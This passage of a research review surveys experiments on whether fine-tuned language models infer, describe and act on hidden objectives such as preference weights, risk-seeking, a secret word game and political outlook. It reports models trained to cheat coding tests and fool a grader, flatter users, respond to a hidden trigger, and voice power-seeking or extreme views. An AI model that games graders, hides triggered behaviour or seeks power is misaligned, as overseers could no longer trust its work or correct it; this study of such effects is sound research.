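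A third experiment tested whether practice also helps with preferences that nobody trained into the models. The experimenters introduced 100 new characters making new kinds of purchases, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had not been trained on any of these characters' choices, so they had to infer what each one would want. Practice with the old characters raised the correlation from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

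This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the random weights no longer rule out guesswork. A model that uses common sense to choose a cereal can also use it to describe the choice, without any information about how it decided. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) found that even before any fine-tuning on choices, all but the smallest of the models tested gave reports that matched their choices better than chance, and suggests common sense as the explanation. Practice may have taught GPT-4o to apply its common sense more consistently, or to make better use of the scale from −100 to 100.

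### Choosing well before reporting well

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, again using 100 characters with hidden weights. They avoided the missing-scale problem by rescaling each character's weights so that the largest in magnitude was always 100 or −100.

The main model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, learned to choose according to the true weights long before it could accurately report the weights it was using. At an early checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of .82 with the true weights but only about .25 with the weights it reported. By a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to .92 and .83, even though the training data contained only choices throughout. The early checkpoint chose about as well as GPT-4o had in the original experiment, but its reports were much worse.

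The delay does not always occur. When Atkinson and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 4 31B with various settings, its reports improved together with its choices in some runs, while in others it learned to choose well but its reports stayed poor to the end. The .83 for Qwen is also a favourable result, because the experimenters tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one that did best on choices and reports together.

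They also tested the Qwen checkpoints with written reasoning switched on, though they had trained the model without it. With reasoning on, the reports stayed fairly accurate throughout, with no early collapse. This was a single run, but it suggests that the early checkpoint had the information and could not retrieve it in one step. A model that can write out its reasoning might work through some imaginary choices and see which attributes decide them. That would be a useful way to find out its preferences, but it would not strictly be out-of-context reasoning.

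### Where the reports come from

A model can give a correct report without observing its own decision process. Plunkett and colleagues call one such possibility cached self-knowledge. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might both make the model choose as Macbeth would and store a separate description of what Macbeth likes. The model could then repeat that description without using the process that makes its choices. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, use "causal bypassing" for any case where an intervention makes a model report its internal state correctly by a route that does not depend on that state.

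In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say the experiment has strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but that the model's reports may still reflect stored self-knowledge. Before calling a report introspection, they want evidence that the model forms representations about its own representations.

The model may get the weights from its decision process or from a separate stored description of Macbeth's tastes, but this dispute matters less for whether models can recover a hidden objective. No training example contained a weight, so in either case the model had to extract the weights from Macbeth's choices.

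### Always taking the gamble

Taking risks is a much simpler objective. Jan Betley and colleagues introduced this setting in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), where they fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking choices and then asked them about their attitude to risk. When they asked how the model would describe its predisposition in deciding between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". Lindsey (2026) quotes this question in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

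A typical choice is between a large reward with a 50% probability and a smaller one that is certain. Choosing the gamble shows a taste for risk only if it is worth less on average than the certain reward. Someone who just wants the highest average winnings would also choose an even chance of $100, worth $50 on average, over a certain $40, but not over a certain $60. As with Macbeth's condos, separating the explanations takes a suitable set of choices, but here the learner only has to find one disposition that fits them all.

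Wang and colleagues reproduced the result with Gemma 3 12B, the model they had used for hidden cities and functions. They trained some versions to choose the risky option in various made-up situations and others to choose the safe one. Nothing in the training data labelled either option as risky or safe, but the trained models could identify their own attitude to risk. Adapters in every layer worked as well as an adapter in one layer for this task, but not for the cities and functions tasks.

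In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained the smaller Gemma 2 9B to take risks. Among other things, they asked it to choose between the words "risk" and "safety", to guess how it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries, and to rate its own attitude to risk from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). All of its answers matched its training.

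A perfect score is less impressive here than it would be for Macbeth, because the model has to get only one fact about itself right and there are only two likely answers. Bozoukov and colleagues also give no score for the model before training, so we don't know how often it would have called itself risk-seeking anyway. The closest thing to a baseline comes from another part of their work with a different model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. When they altered its activations using what it had learned from writing insecure code, only 10% or 11% of its answers to the risk questions counted as risk-seeking, so that model, at least, did not call itself risk-seeking by default.

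Models have more trouble reporting an attitude that depends on circumstances. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when the prompt contained a certain trigger and to avoid them otherwise. Gemma did this almost perfectly in new situations, but it could not report that its behaviour depended on a trigger, and it did worse on those questions than the original model. Betley and colleagues got better results on the same task, so the failure may be due to Gemma or the training method.

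### Training a precise level of risk aversion

Economists have since shown that fine-tuning can set how much risk a model will accept. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between investments described by their expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the outcome varies. One option, for instance, offered an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with 20%. They scored each investment as

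value = expected return − β × risk,

where β says how much return the investor will give up to avoid a unit of risk. The ratio of two effects determines β: how strongly risk puts the model off, divided by how strongly return attracts it. It is therefore the kind of quantity that choices can reveal.

Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of β, one close to indifference and one clearly risk-averse. They then estimated β from the model's choices between investments it had not seen in training.

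| | Target β | Recovered β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly indifferent to risk | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| Risk-averse | 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

Both estimates are close to their targets, especially compared with the original model's β of about 0.009. But both targets fall just outside the 95% confidence intervals, although Buchanan and Foster write that they lie within them. With these standard errors, the intervals run from about 0.000081 to 0.000093 and from about 0.00453 to 0.00459.

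The training also gave the model much more information than a list of choices would. For every pair of investments, Buchanan and Foster calculated the exact odds that a chooser with the target β would prefer one to the other, and trained the model to match those odds. The model therefore learned the strength of each preference as well as its direction, while a bare choice would show only the direction. Their result shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can store a precise attitude to risk in its weights and apply it to new investments. It is weaker evidence about whether the model could have inferred that attitude from choices alone. They tested the model only on choices and did not ask it to describe its attitude.

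Buchanan and Foster found that most of the models they tested preferred one position in the list to the other even when the two options were identical. Adding a third option that was clearly worse than both could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. An experimenter who ignores these habits when inferring an objective from a model's choices may mistake them for part of the objective, so Buchanan and Foster corrected for position before estimating β.

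### A word the model must not say

Weights and attitudes to risk describe what a chooser likes in an option, but a goal can also be an outcome that a chooser pursues over several steps. Betley and colleagues tested this kind of goal with a conversation game called Make Me Say, and Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma 2 27B.

In the game, one speaker tries to get the other to say a secret word. The first speaker must not say the word, and loses if the other works out what it is. The second speaker doesn't know there is a game. Someone whose word is "ring" might bring up weddings or jewellery and hope the other person says it. Bozoukov and colleagues trained one model to play for "ring" and another for "spring".

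The researchers then asked the models which word they wanted the user to say, giving them a list of ten that included "pipe", "jungle", "balloon" and "ring". In other questions, they asked for a dictionary definition of the word or for a film title containing it. They also told the model that the user had just said "ring" and asked the model how it felt.

Depending on the training method, 66% to 72% of the answers fitted the goal for "ring" and 56% to 68% for "spring". Picking at random from the list of ten words would be right 10% of the time, but the other questions have no obvious chance level, and Bozoukov and colleagues again give no score for an untrained model. A useful comparison would be how often a model trained to say "spring" gives answers that fit "ring". Treutlein and colleagues used this kind of comparison for hidden functions.

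Still, the training examples show this objective much less directly than they show an attitude to risk. A risky-choice prompt includes the preferred option, but in the game the model's own lines never contain the target word, and a remark about weddings could serve many goals. The model has to connect what many conversations have in common with a word, and then connect that word with a question about its goal. The lower scores may reflect this difficulty, but they are not directly comparable because the experiments also used different models and questions.

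### Macbeth's preferences and the model's own

When GPT-4o reports that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, it is describing a preference it has only while imagining it is Macbeth. This is similar in form to learning that the function `kwoats` divides by 4. The name "Macbeth" is a label for five hidden preference weights, and the test measures whether the model can report them. A person could learn Macbeth's tastes in the same way without coming to share them.

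The questions about risk are about the model itself, not a named investor. The model trained to gamble later describes itself as risk-seeking when the prompt mentions no character and shows none of its earlier choices. The same is true of the word game, where the model is asked what word "you" want the user to say.

Plunkett and colleagues used named characters partly to keep the hundred kinds of purchase distinct, and partly because companies often train models to deny having preferences of their own. In later runs they dropped the characters, told the models to make their own choices, and got similar results. A model can therefore report detailed preferences that it has learned as its own.

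Even then, the preferences are narrower than an attitude to risk. Without the name "Macbeth", the model can still use the word "condo" to identify which five weights to apply. The hundred sets of weights are also random, so they will favour low prices for one kind of purchase and high prices for another, and no general taste fits them all. If training began to produce a broader preference, the examples would tend to cancel it. In the gambling data, every example favours the same attitude to risk, whatever the choice is about, so a general disposition is the simplest thing that fits.

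Researchers still need to observe what a model does, not just how it describes itself. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activations of four open models, which they had not fine-tuned, to make them more or less inclined to take risks. Changes based on descriptions of personality, including the personalities of risk-takers, clearly affected questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but did not clearly affect play in two gambling games in any of 40 tests. Changes based on the models' own decisions in the games affected play in all 16 tests but affected questionnaire answers only weakly and inconsistently.

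This makes it more surprising that fine-tuning Gemma on risky choices also changed how it describes itself. The two results may differ because fine-tuning affects a model differently than changing its activations directly, or because "risk or safety?" is easier to answer than a personality questionnaire. Either way, a model that describes itself as a risk-taker can still make safe choices.

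## Does the objective govern behaviour beyond the training examples?

A model can learn a preference from its training examples, and even describe it, without acting on it anywhere else. The Llama that Buchanan and Foster trained to be risk-averse was also risk-averse about investments it had not seen, but it was still choosing between investments. A harder test is to change the topic, the instructions or the kind of work and see whether the preference still affects the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning experiments from 2026 show that an outlook can carry over to new topics, though not always in the direction the experimenter expects, and that a habit can carry over to new instructions under some conditions. The evidence about effort is mixed, and it comes from preferences that models already had.

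### From tax policy to criminal justice

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of calmly worded answers about one subject, then questioned it about others. For the main sets, they prepared a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose. On the best way to design a tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses how taxes on capital harm investment, and the left-leaning one stresses how much capital income goes to the richest people. Both positions are defensible. The researchers used keyword filters and read the answers themselves to check that each set stayed on its subject.

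The other sets had 50 to 150 examples. In one, the answers came from a country music fan with conservative tastes, and in another from someone who prefers hip-hop, pop and indie. Others covered food safety, practical finance and supplements. A set of 50 answers about workplace policy read like a human-resources consultant who traces individual problems to unfair structures.

The hidden variable here is a political outlook. The economics answers state opinions about economics, so the model does not have to infer those, but no example contains an opinion about policing or the environment. A view on capital taxes does not logically imply one on policing, but the two tend to go together among the people who wrote the model's pretraining text. The inference is therefore looser than the one about City 50337, because a set of distances restricts where a city can be.

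### Measuring how far the outlook spreads

Another copy of GPT-4.1 judged the political lean of each answer on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For each question,

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before,

so a negative number is a move to the right. Graham and colleagues call the range of untrained topics with a reliable shift the *breadth* of the generalisation. What they call *amplification* is the gap between the shift after fine-tuning and the shift when the original model merely has five of the training examples in its prompt.

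The table gives the shifts for five of the ten political topics they tested and the average for all ten.

| Topic | Right-leaning training | Five right-leaning examples in the prompt | Left-leaning training | Five left-leaning examples in the prompt | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.28 | +0.07 | +0.19 | +0.18 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.32 | −0.08 | +0.18 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
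| Science and technology | −0.17 | −0.02 | +0.23 | +0.15 | −0.04 |
| Health and medicine | −0.13 | 0.00 | +0.23 | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.14 | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Average of all ten | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.21 | +0.15 | −0.05 |

Fine-tuning on right-leaning or left-leaning economics shifted answers on all ten topics in the same political direction. Answers about everyday matters such as holiday plans and food also shifted, but less. The workplace-policy answers, which a company might plausibly use for training, produced about 90% of the leftward shift of the left-leaning economics set.

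A language model used as a judge may have a political lean, so the researchers also ran a version of the test without a judge. The models chose between a right-coded and a left-coded option on each of 159 questions. GPT-4.1 chose the left-coded option 84% of the time after left-leaning training and 23% of the time after right-leaning training.

As a negative control, Graham and colleagues asked 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The political scores barely moved, so it is unlikely that fine-tuning pushes every score in one direction. The same control worked less well for food safety, where the judge scored answers from rigorous to credulous. The score of one model, trained on accurate advice in the voice of a wellness magazine, rose by 0.27 on the hobby questions, more than the 0.21 on questions about science. The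 hobby questions don't involve pseudoscience, so the scale was probably measuring tone as well as belief.

Some of the political shift may be shallow too. Models trained on right-leaning answers became slightly more likely to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise, and models trained on left-leaning ones became more likely to turn left. Neither group changed its preference between east and west. Economic views have no bearing on which way to turn, so associations between words must explain part of the effect.

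Most alarmingly, some models gave extreme opinions when simply asked what they thought about immigrants, Jewish people or a similar subject. A judge classed 28% of answers as extreme after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics and 51% after fine-tuning on the conservative music set, compared with none for the original model or the balanced one. However, when prompts pushed for extreme views, the right-leaning economics model became more willing to endorse extremism on both sides. Its score rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on left-wing prompts and from 0.09 to 0.28 on right-wing ones. A right-wing outlook would explain only the increase on right-wing prompts. Fine-tuning on almost any data can weaken a model's safety training, which probably explains part of both increases.

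### Why balanced answers also caused a shift

Fine-tuning on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. Its score on new economics questions went from 0.54, a little left of the middle, to 0.50. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-coded implications compared with the model's starting point. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to be even-handed, which would produce the same shift.

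In the replication on Gemma 3 12B, right-leaning training shifted the model's score by −0.04, left-leaning training by +0.09, and balanced training by −0.06. The balanced answers therefore moved Gemma further right than the right-leaning ones. Gemma started at 0.58 and was still on the left side of the scale after either right-leaning or balanced training. From these scores alone, we cannot tell whether the right-leaning examples taught Gemma a right-wing outlook or just a more neutral tone.

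The forced choices are more informative. Gemma originally picked the left-coded option 39% of the time. This fell to 21% after right-leaning training and 32% after balanced training, and rose to 46% after left-leaning training. The right-leaning examples had a larger effect than the balanced ones, as expected. But balanced training also moved Gemma further from an even split, which learning to be even-handed would not explain. It is hard to build a set of examples with no outlook, and the apparent size of a shift depends heavily on how it is measured.

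### Five examples in the prompt

Graham and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 already connects economics with criminal justice before fine-tuning. They put five random question-and-answer pairs from the training set into the original model's prompt and told it to keep the same style and values on all topics, which gave the prompt a better chance of matching fine-tuning. If the model makes the connection after reading these examples, the connection must already exist in it, and fine-tuning only has to strengthen it.

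On new economics questions, the prompt moved the model nearly as much as fine-tuning did. With right-leaning examples, the prompt moved it by −0.21 and fine-tuning by −0.26. With left-leaning examples, the shifts were +0.17 and +0.24, respectively.

Graham and colleagues say that, on other topics, the prompt indicates the direction of the shift and fine-tuning takes it further. This fits the left-leaning examples well, since putting them in the prompt produced about three quarters of the shift that fine-tuning did. The right-leaning examples produced almost none of the fine-tuned shift, and on criminal justice they moved the model slightly to the left. GPT-4.1 leans left by default, so five examples may be enough to move it further left but not to move it back to the right. When the researchers mixed an equal number of ordinary helpful answers into the training data, about half of the leftward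 shift remained, but very little of the rightward shift did.

A developer who used five examples as a quick preview would therefore have missed most of the right-leaning data's effect. The comparison also doesn't establish what caused the gap. The fine-tuned model saw 200 examples four times each, so it may have shifted further because it had more evidence, because its weights changed, or both.

The researchers tried their method on data from another experiment. Chua and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to say it is conscious, then measured 20 attitudes that were not in the training data. On average, the fine-tuned model expressed these attitudes 31.5% of the time. The original model did so 27.4% of the time with ten of the training examples in its prompt, and 82.3% of the time when told to pretend to be conscious.

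The first two averages are close, but the two models differ on individual attitudes. A desire for more power appeared in 51% of the fine-tuned model's answers and 87% of the prompted model's. Approval of AI that improves itself appeared in 94% and 50%, respectively. Across the 20 attitudes, the typical gap was 14 percentage points. Putting the examples in a prompt roughly predicted how much fine-tuning would change the model overall, but poorly predicted which attitudes it would adopt. The prediction failed completely for insecure code, because a prompt did not reproduce emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that fine-tuning on such code can cause.

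### Sports teams and politics

A model may not learn the outlook that seems obvious to the experimenter. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name a favourite team. One version had 98 examples with teams from coastal American states, and the other had 99 with teams from the South. Every example consisted of the same question and an answer that gave only a team. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the southern model more conservative, as people in those regions tend to be.

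To test this, Terry had fixed nine questions in advance, asking the models to rate from 0 to 9 how much they supported things like gay marriage, immigration and each of the two main parties.

| Model | Predicted shift | Result | Did it match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal | More liberal | Large changes with no clear political direction | No |
| Southern | More conservative | Large changes, mostly similar to the coastal model's | No |

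Both models expressed more support than the original model for the right to bear arms, a conservative position, and both also supported abortion. They often rated the immigration enforcement agency ICE 0, where the original had rated it 5, and sometimes rated gay marriage 1, where the original had almost always rated it 9.

The training clearly changed the models' political answers, but there is little sign that they had inferred a region's politics. Terry suggests that they may have learned to voice opinions, which the original model usually declines to do, or that they had become less coherent. When asked to explain an unusual rating, the models sometimes contradicted it, took it back or produced nonsense. One justified its rating for abortion with a remark about tacos. A useful comparison would be a model trained to name a favourite colour. If its political answers changed in the same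 way, sport and geography would not explain the change.

A list of teams is also much weaker evidence of a political outlook than 200 paragraphs on economic policy, since many liberals support southern teams. The failed prediction therefore doesn't contradict the economics results. But it shows why an experimenter needs to train in two opposite directions, because with the southern model alone, the low ratings for gay marriage would have looked like a success.

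### When a habit stays with its instructions

Unlike Graham and colleagues, who changed the topic, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. They trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to each do one of four things: mention goblins, keep their reasoning short, flatter the user, or cheat on coding tasks by writing programs that pass only the visible tests. All the examples in a training set had the same system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or a description of a character. With 15 system prompts, four behaviours and two models, they trained 120 versions.

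They then measured how closely each behaviour was tied to its original instructions:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

In one run with the helpful-assistant prompt, Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. The difference, called narrowness, was 16.6 points. It would be zero if the habit were equally common everywhere.

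To explain the differences, Zhao and colleagues propose that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant it presents when it has no special instructions, also influences the other characters it plays. In their account, training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default changes a part of the model that all its characters share, so the habit spreads. If the prompt evokes a very different character, training mostly changes that character.

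To test this, they measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activations before any fine-tuning, comparing average activations over 10,000 web texts with and without the prompt. Prompts that changed the activations more led to narrower habits, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

They also directly changed the mentor's distance from the default. They first trained the model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would without a system prompt. When they then trained it to cheat under the same prompt, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, so the cheating was just as common under other instructions. The narrowness of flattery fell from 26.0 to 5.6, but the goblin habit's fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. As a check, they trained one unrelated character to respond like another, which hardly changed the mentor's distance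 from the default. This training still reduced the narrowness of flattery to 16.9, though it made cheating narrower. Part of the effect on flattery may therefore come from extra training of any kind.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt while penalising any change in how it responded without a system prompt. It then mentioned goblins in 61.0% of its answers under the training prompt but only 4.5% under other prompts. A similar penalty worked in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it answers to copy. Without the penalty, Qwen learned to fool the automatic grader for its coding tasks and did so in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the prompt. With the penalty, it did so in at most 0.2% of answers under every prompt, including the training prompt.

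If this account is right, the shoppers' preferences in the previous section should mostly be limited to the characters the model was told to imagine being. Macbeth's taste in condos, for example, should have little effect when the model isn't playing Macbeth. The economics answers were ordinary replies with no character for the model to play, so they should affect its default behaviour more. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to expect preferences to depend on character. It found an internal measure of preference that ranks harmful tasks below harmless ones, and the ranking flips when the model plays an evil persona.

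One of Graham and colleagues' results seems to show the opposite. When they rewrote their right-leaning economics answers in ChatGPT's usual tone without changing the content, the average shift shrank from about −0.20 to −0.13, so answers closer to the default led to less spread. But they changed the answers, while Zhao and colleagues changed only the instructions. An unusual voice in the answers may itself push the model towards a different persona, which brings its own opinions on other topics.

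Zhao and colleagues tested their account only with fixed system prompts, so it may not apply when a character or situation emerges over a long conversation. They also say that distance can be used to rank training prompts but cannot predict exactly how far a behaviour will spread.

### Preferences that do not make a model try harder

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models will work for what they want, as people usually do. They did no fine-tuning and studied preferences that seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, already had.

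Each model first made thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different numbers of people or animals, or adopting different policies. The researchers used these choices to estimate a score, called a utility, for each outcome. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had left out of the estimation.

They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote two entries, one to win funding for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged the two entries without knowing which outcomes were at stake.

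More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the rest (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for these entries, and larger gaps in utility did not produce one. Letting the models reason before writing their essays also made no difference.

Adding a plea for maximum effort produced the entry the judges preferred 76.8% of the time, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2% of the time. These checks show that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. But both changes give the model information about how to perform, whereas an incentive only gives it a reason to perform well.

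In a third check, which is closer to the main test, the models' entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with nothing at stake when winning would fund something harmful. An outcome can therefore affect the quality of a model's work without any instruction about effort. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and the models' rankings of pandas, people and policies did not affect the quality of their work.

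*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence from economic games. It used models' answers to preference questions to predict the outcomes of their final-round moves, when there was no later round to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would earn.

Other experiments have found that models' preferences influence choices that should be random. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, had models rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them in new conversations to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity, but at only 0.14 when it could use a tool that flipped a coin. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. The ratings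 might partly reflect what a model thinks is good for the user, although for most models they predicted the picks better than a separate score for the user's welfare did.

Picking an activity is still a choice between two options, like the questions used to measure preferences. An exploratory experiment in the same work is a better comparison with the writing competition because it measured persistence. The models had to send money with a tool that always failed, and they made more attempts for some recipients than for others. The results may differ because the recipient was part of the task itself, while the sponsor's donation was a remote consequence of doing a different task well. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) similarly found preferences about the work itself. Its 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, and they picked shorter tasks when the work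 was tedious than when it was creative.

A fitted preference is therefore best understood as a compact description of a set of choices. An accuracy of 94.4% shows that one ranking describes the choices well, and the ranking allows good predictions about more choices of the same kind. An objective should also predict what the model does in a task that played no part in the fitting, and the ranking failed to do this in the writing competition. The political outlook that GPT-4.1 picked up from economics answers does predict its opinions on subjects outside the training data, but this is a weaker test because the model gives up nothing by stating an opinion.

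Zhou and Ackerman tested preferences left over from ordinary training. A preference deliberately strengthened through fine-tuning might motivate a model more. This would be simple to test by training a model on choices that consistently favour one kind of outcome, as Plunkett and colleagues did, and then checking whether it writes a better essay when that outcome is the prize.

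## What changes inside the model, and why does training favour it?

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on economics answers changed its opinions on policing, and fine-tuning Gemma on gambles changed how it described itself. Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-4.1's weights, but they can examine what training altered inside open models such as Gemma. The change is often simple. In several of these experiments, fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector to the model's activations whatever the text is about, and the model's original weights turn that vector into new answers.

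### What an adapter can add

For each token, a language model carries a list of several thousand numbers, its activations, from layer to layer. Each layer reads the list, multiplies it by matrices of weights and adds the result back in. A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, A and B, next to it. In the notation of Bozoukov and colleagues, the adapted layer computes

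h = (W + (α/r) BA) x,

where x is the input, h is the output, r is the adapter's rank and α is a constant that scales its effect. If W has d rows and k columns, the adapter has r(d + k) adjustable numbers, while W has dk. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, that means 8,000 numbers at rank 1, compared with 16 million for the whole matrix.

At rank 1, A is a single row, a, and B is a single column, b. The adapter then adds

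α (a · x) b.

A rank-1 adapter always pushes along the same direction, b, and the input affects only the size and sign of the push. An adapter of higher rank adds up several such terms. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes each term as a form of conditional steering, in which the row of A measures how well the input matches some pattern and the column of B gives the direction of the push. A rank-64 adapter could therefore push different tokens in very different directions.

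A steering vector lacks this flexibility. It is a fixed list of numbers that an experimenter adds to the activations at chosen tokens, without changing any weights.

### Nearly the same direction at every token

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with rank-64 adapters and found that training used little of the adapters' flexibility. They put an adapter in a single layer so that all the changes from fine-tuning were in one place. They ran the model on one of its training examples and on an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson, and recorded the vector that the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of each text.

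They computed the cosine similarity of all 780 pairs of these 40 vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the city, function and risk tasks, it was almost always close to 1 or −1. The adapter pushed the activations along one line, even when the model was processing text about Nelson. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the push could still be much stronger at some tokens than at others.

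This measurement needs a baseline. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) made a similar measurement on adapters with random weights, comparing the change for each input with the average change. Across 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the average cosine was 0.84 for random adapters and 0.91 for trained ones. The activations that enter an adapter presumably have a lot in common already, so even a random matrix moves them in similar directions. A better test is whether the shared direction produces the behaviour by itself.

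Wang and colleagues extracted a vector from the trained adapter, for instance by averaging the vectors it added across the training examples, and scaled it to the typical length of those additions. For the function 3x + 2, adding this vector to the original model reproduced much of the adapter's effect in the early layers, though less reliably.

They also trained a steering vector without an adapter, starting with a random vector and adjusting its numbers to make the training answers more probable. On the test questions about cities, functions and risk, these vectors did as well as the adapters or better. Adding a single list of numbers in one layer can therefore be enough for a model to answer questions unlike any in its training data.

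### A new meaning for a label, or a new way of choosing

The vector does a different job in different tasks.

| | Risky or safe choices | The function 3x + 2 | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer for a single adapter | 22 | 2 | 15 |
| Adapters in every layer | Worked as well as one | Almost no success | Almost no success |
| Where the trained vector goes | Last token before the answer | The function's code name | The city's code name |
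| Words closest to the extracted vector | Often about risk or caution | No clear meaning | No clear meaning |

The vector can change what the code name stands for without affecting the rest of the prompt when it is applied at the code name, but when it is applied at the last token before the answer, it affects the choice directly, whatever the prompt is about.

The experimenters chose where to add the steering vectors, which made the task easier. An adapter has to learn where to act during training, perhaps by changing the activations a lot at the code name and only slightly elsewhere. Each Gemma model also had to learn only one city or function, while GPT-3.5 learned 19 functions together, which probably requires a different change at each name.

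Overfitting may explain why adapters in every layer failed on cities and functions, but then it is unclear why they worked for risk. Perhaps the risky choices leave less to memorise because a single disposition fits them all.

Researchers can interpret a vector by multiplying it by the matrix that turns a model's final activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the vector would directly make more likely. For a model trained to play safe, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" or "less" in Chinese and Kannada, but also "clarinet". The list for Tokyo was a mix of word fragments in several scripts, including "URI" and "engender". The vector may still be related to Tokyo, because it acts at the code name in a middle layer, where it may mostly affect how later layers handle the label and have little direct effect on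 the next word.

### Does training find something already there?

Wang and colleagues suggest, in what they call a fuzzy hypothesis, that the original model already represents the hidden concept, such as Tokyo or a taste for risk, and that many of its internal processes already use that representation. On this account, training finds a vector that activates the representation. If a vector makes the later layers process "City 50337" much as they would Paris, it lowers the loss on questions about distance. The same vector also helps the model answer questions about the city's food, because the later layers can already answer such questions about Paris. This would explain how training on one kind of question can improve answers to another kind that it never rewarded.

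The evidence only partly supports the simplest version of this hypothesis. If training moves a code name towards the model's representation of London, we would expect the trained vector to resemble a difference vector, calculated as the average activations for "London" in many sentences minus the activations for the code name. Adding this difference vector in an early layer does work, but the trained vectors had very little similarity to it. A vector trained for one function was no closer to the difference vector for that function than to those for other functions. Repeated training runs on the same function also produced vectors with little in common.

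The hypothesis still holds if many different vectors have the same effect on later layers. Gröger and colleagues found some evidence that this can happen. They trained vectors for behaviours such as answering in a particular language, starting from different random seeds, and then tested points along the straight line between two results. Even the weakest point typically kept 99% of the effect, so the solutions belonged to one connected region. The same test on the vectors for a hidden function would show whether the separate runs had found one region or several unrelated solutions.

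A vector can also work without activating a general concept. In the task where Gemma had to gamble only when the prompt contained a trigger, Wang and colleagues added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, yet the model still behaved differently with and without the trigger.

The vector probably works through attention, the mechanism that lets one token draw information from earlier ones. It seems to change the last token's queries, the numbers that determine which information the token draws, so that the token picks up something from the trigger that happens to favour risk. When the experimenters restored the original queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They regard this evidence as preliminary. Like the adapter, the vector fitted the training task almost perfectly but did not enable Gemma to report the trigger.

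### A test on 18 models

Gröger and colleagues tested the idea much more widely. They split what an adapter adds into a part that is the same for every input and a remainder:

adapter's output = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ).

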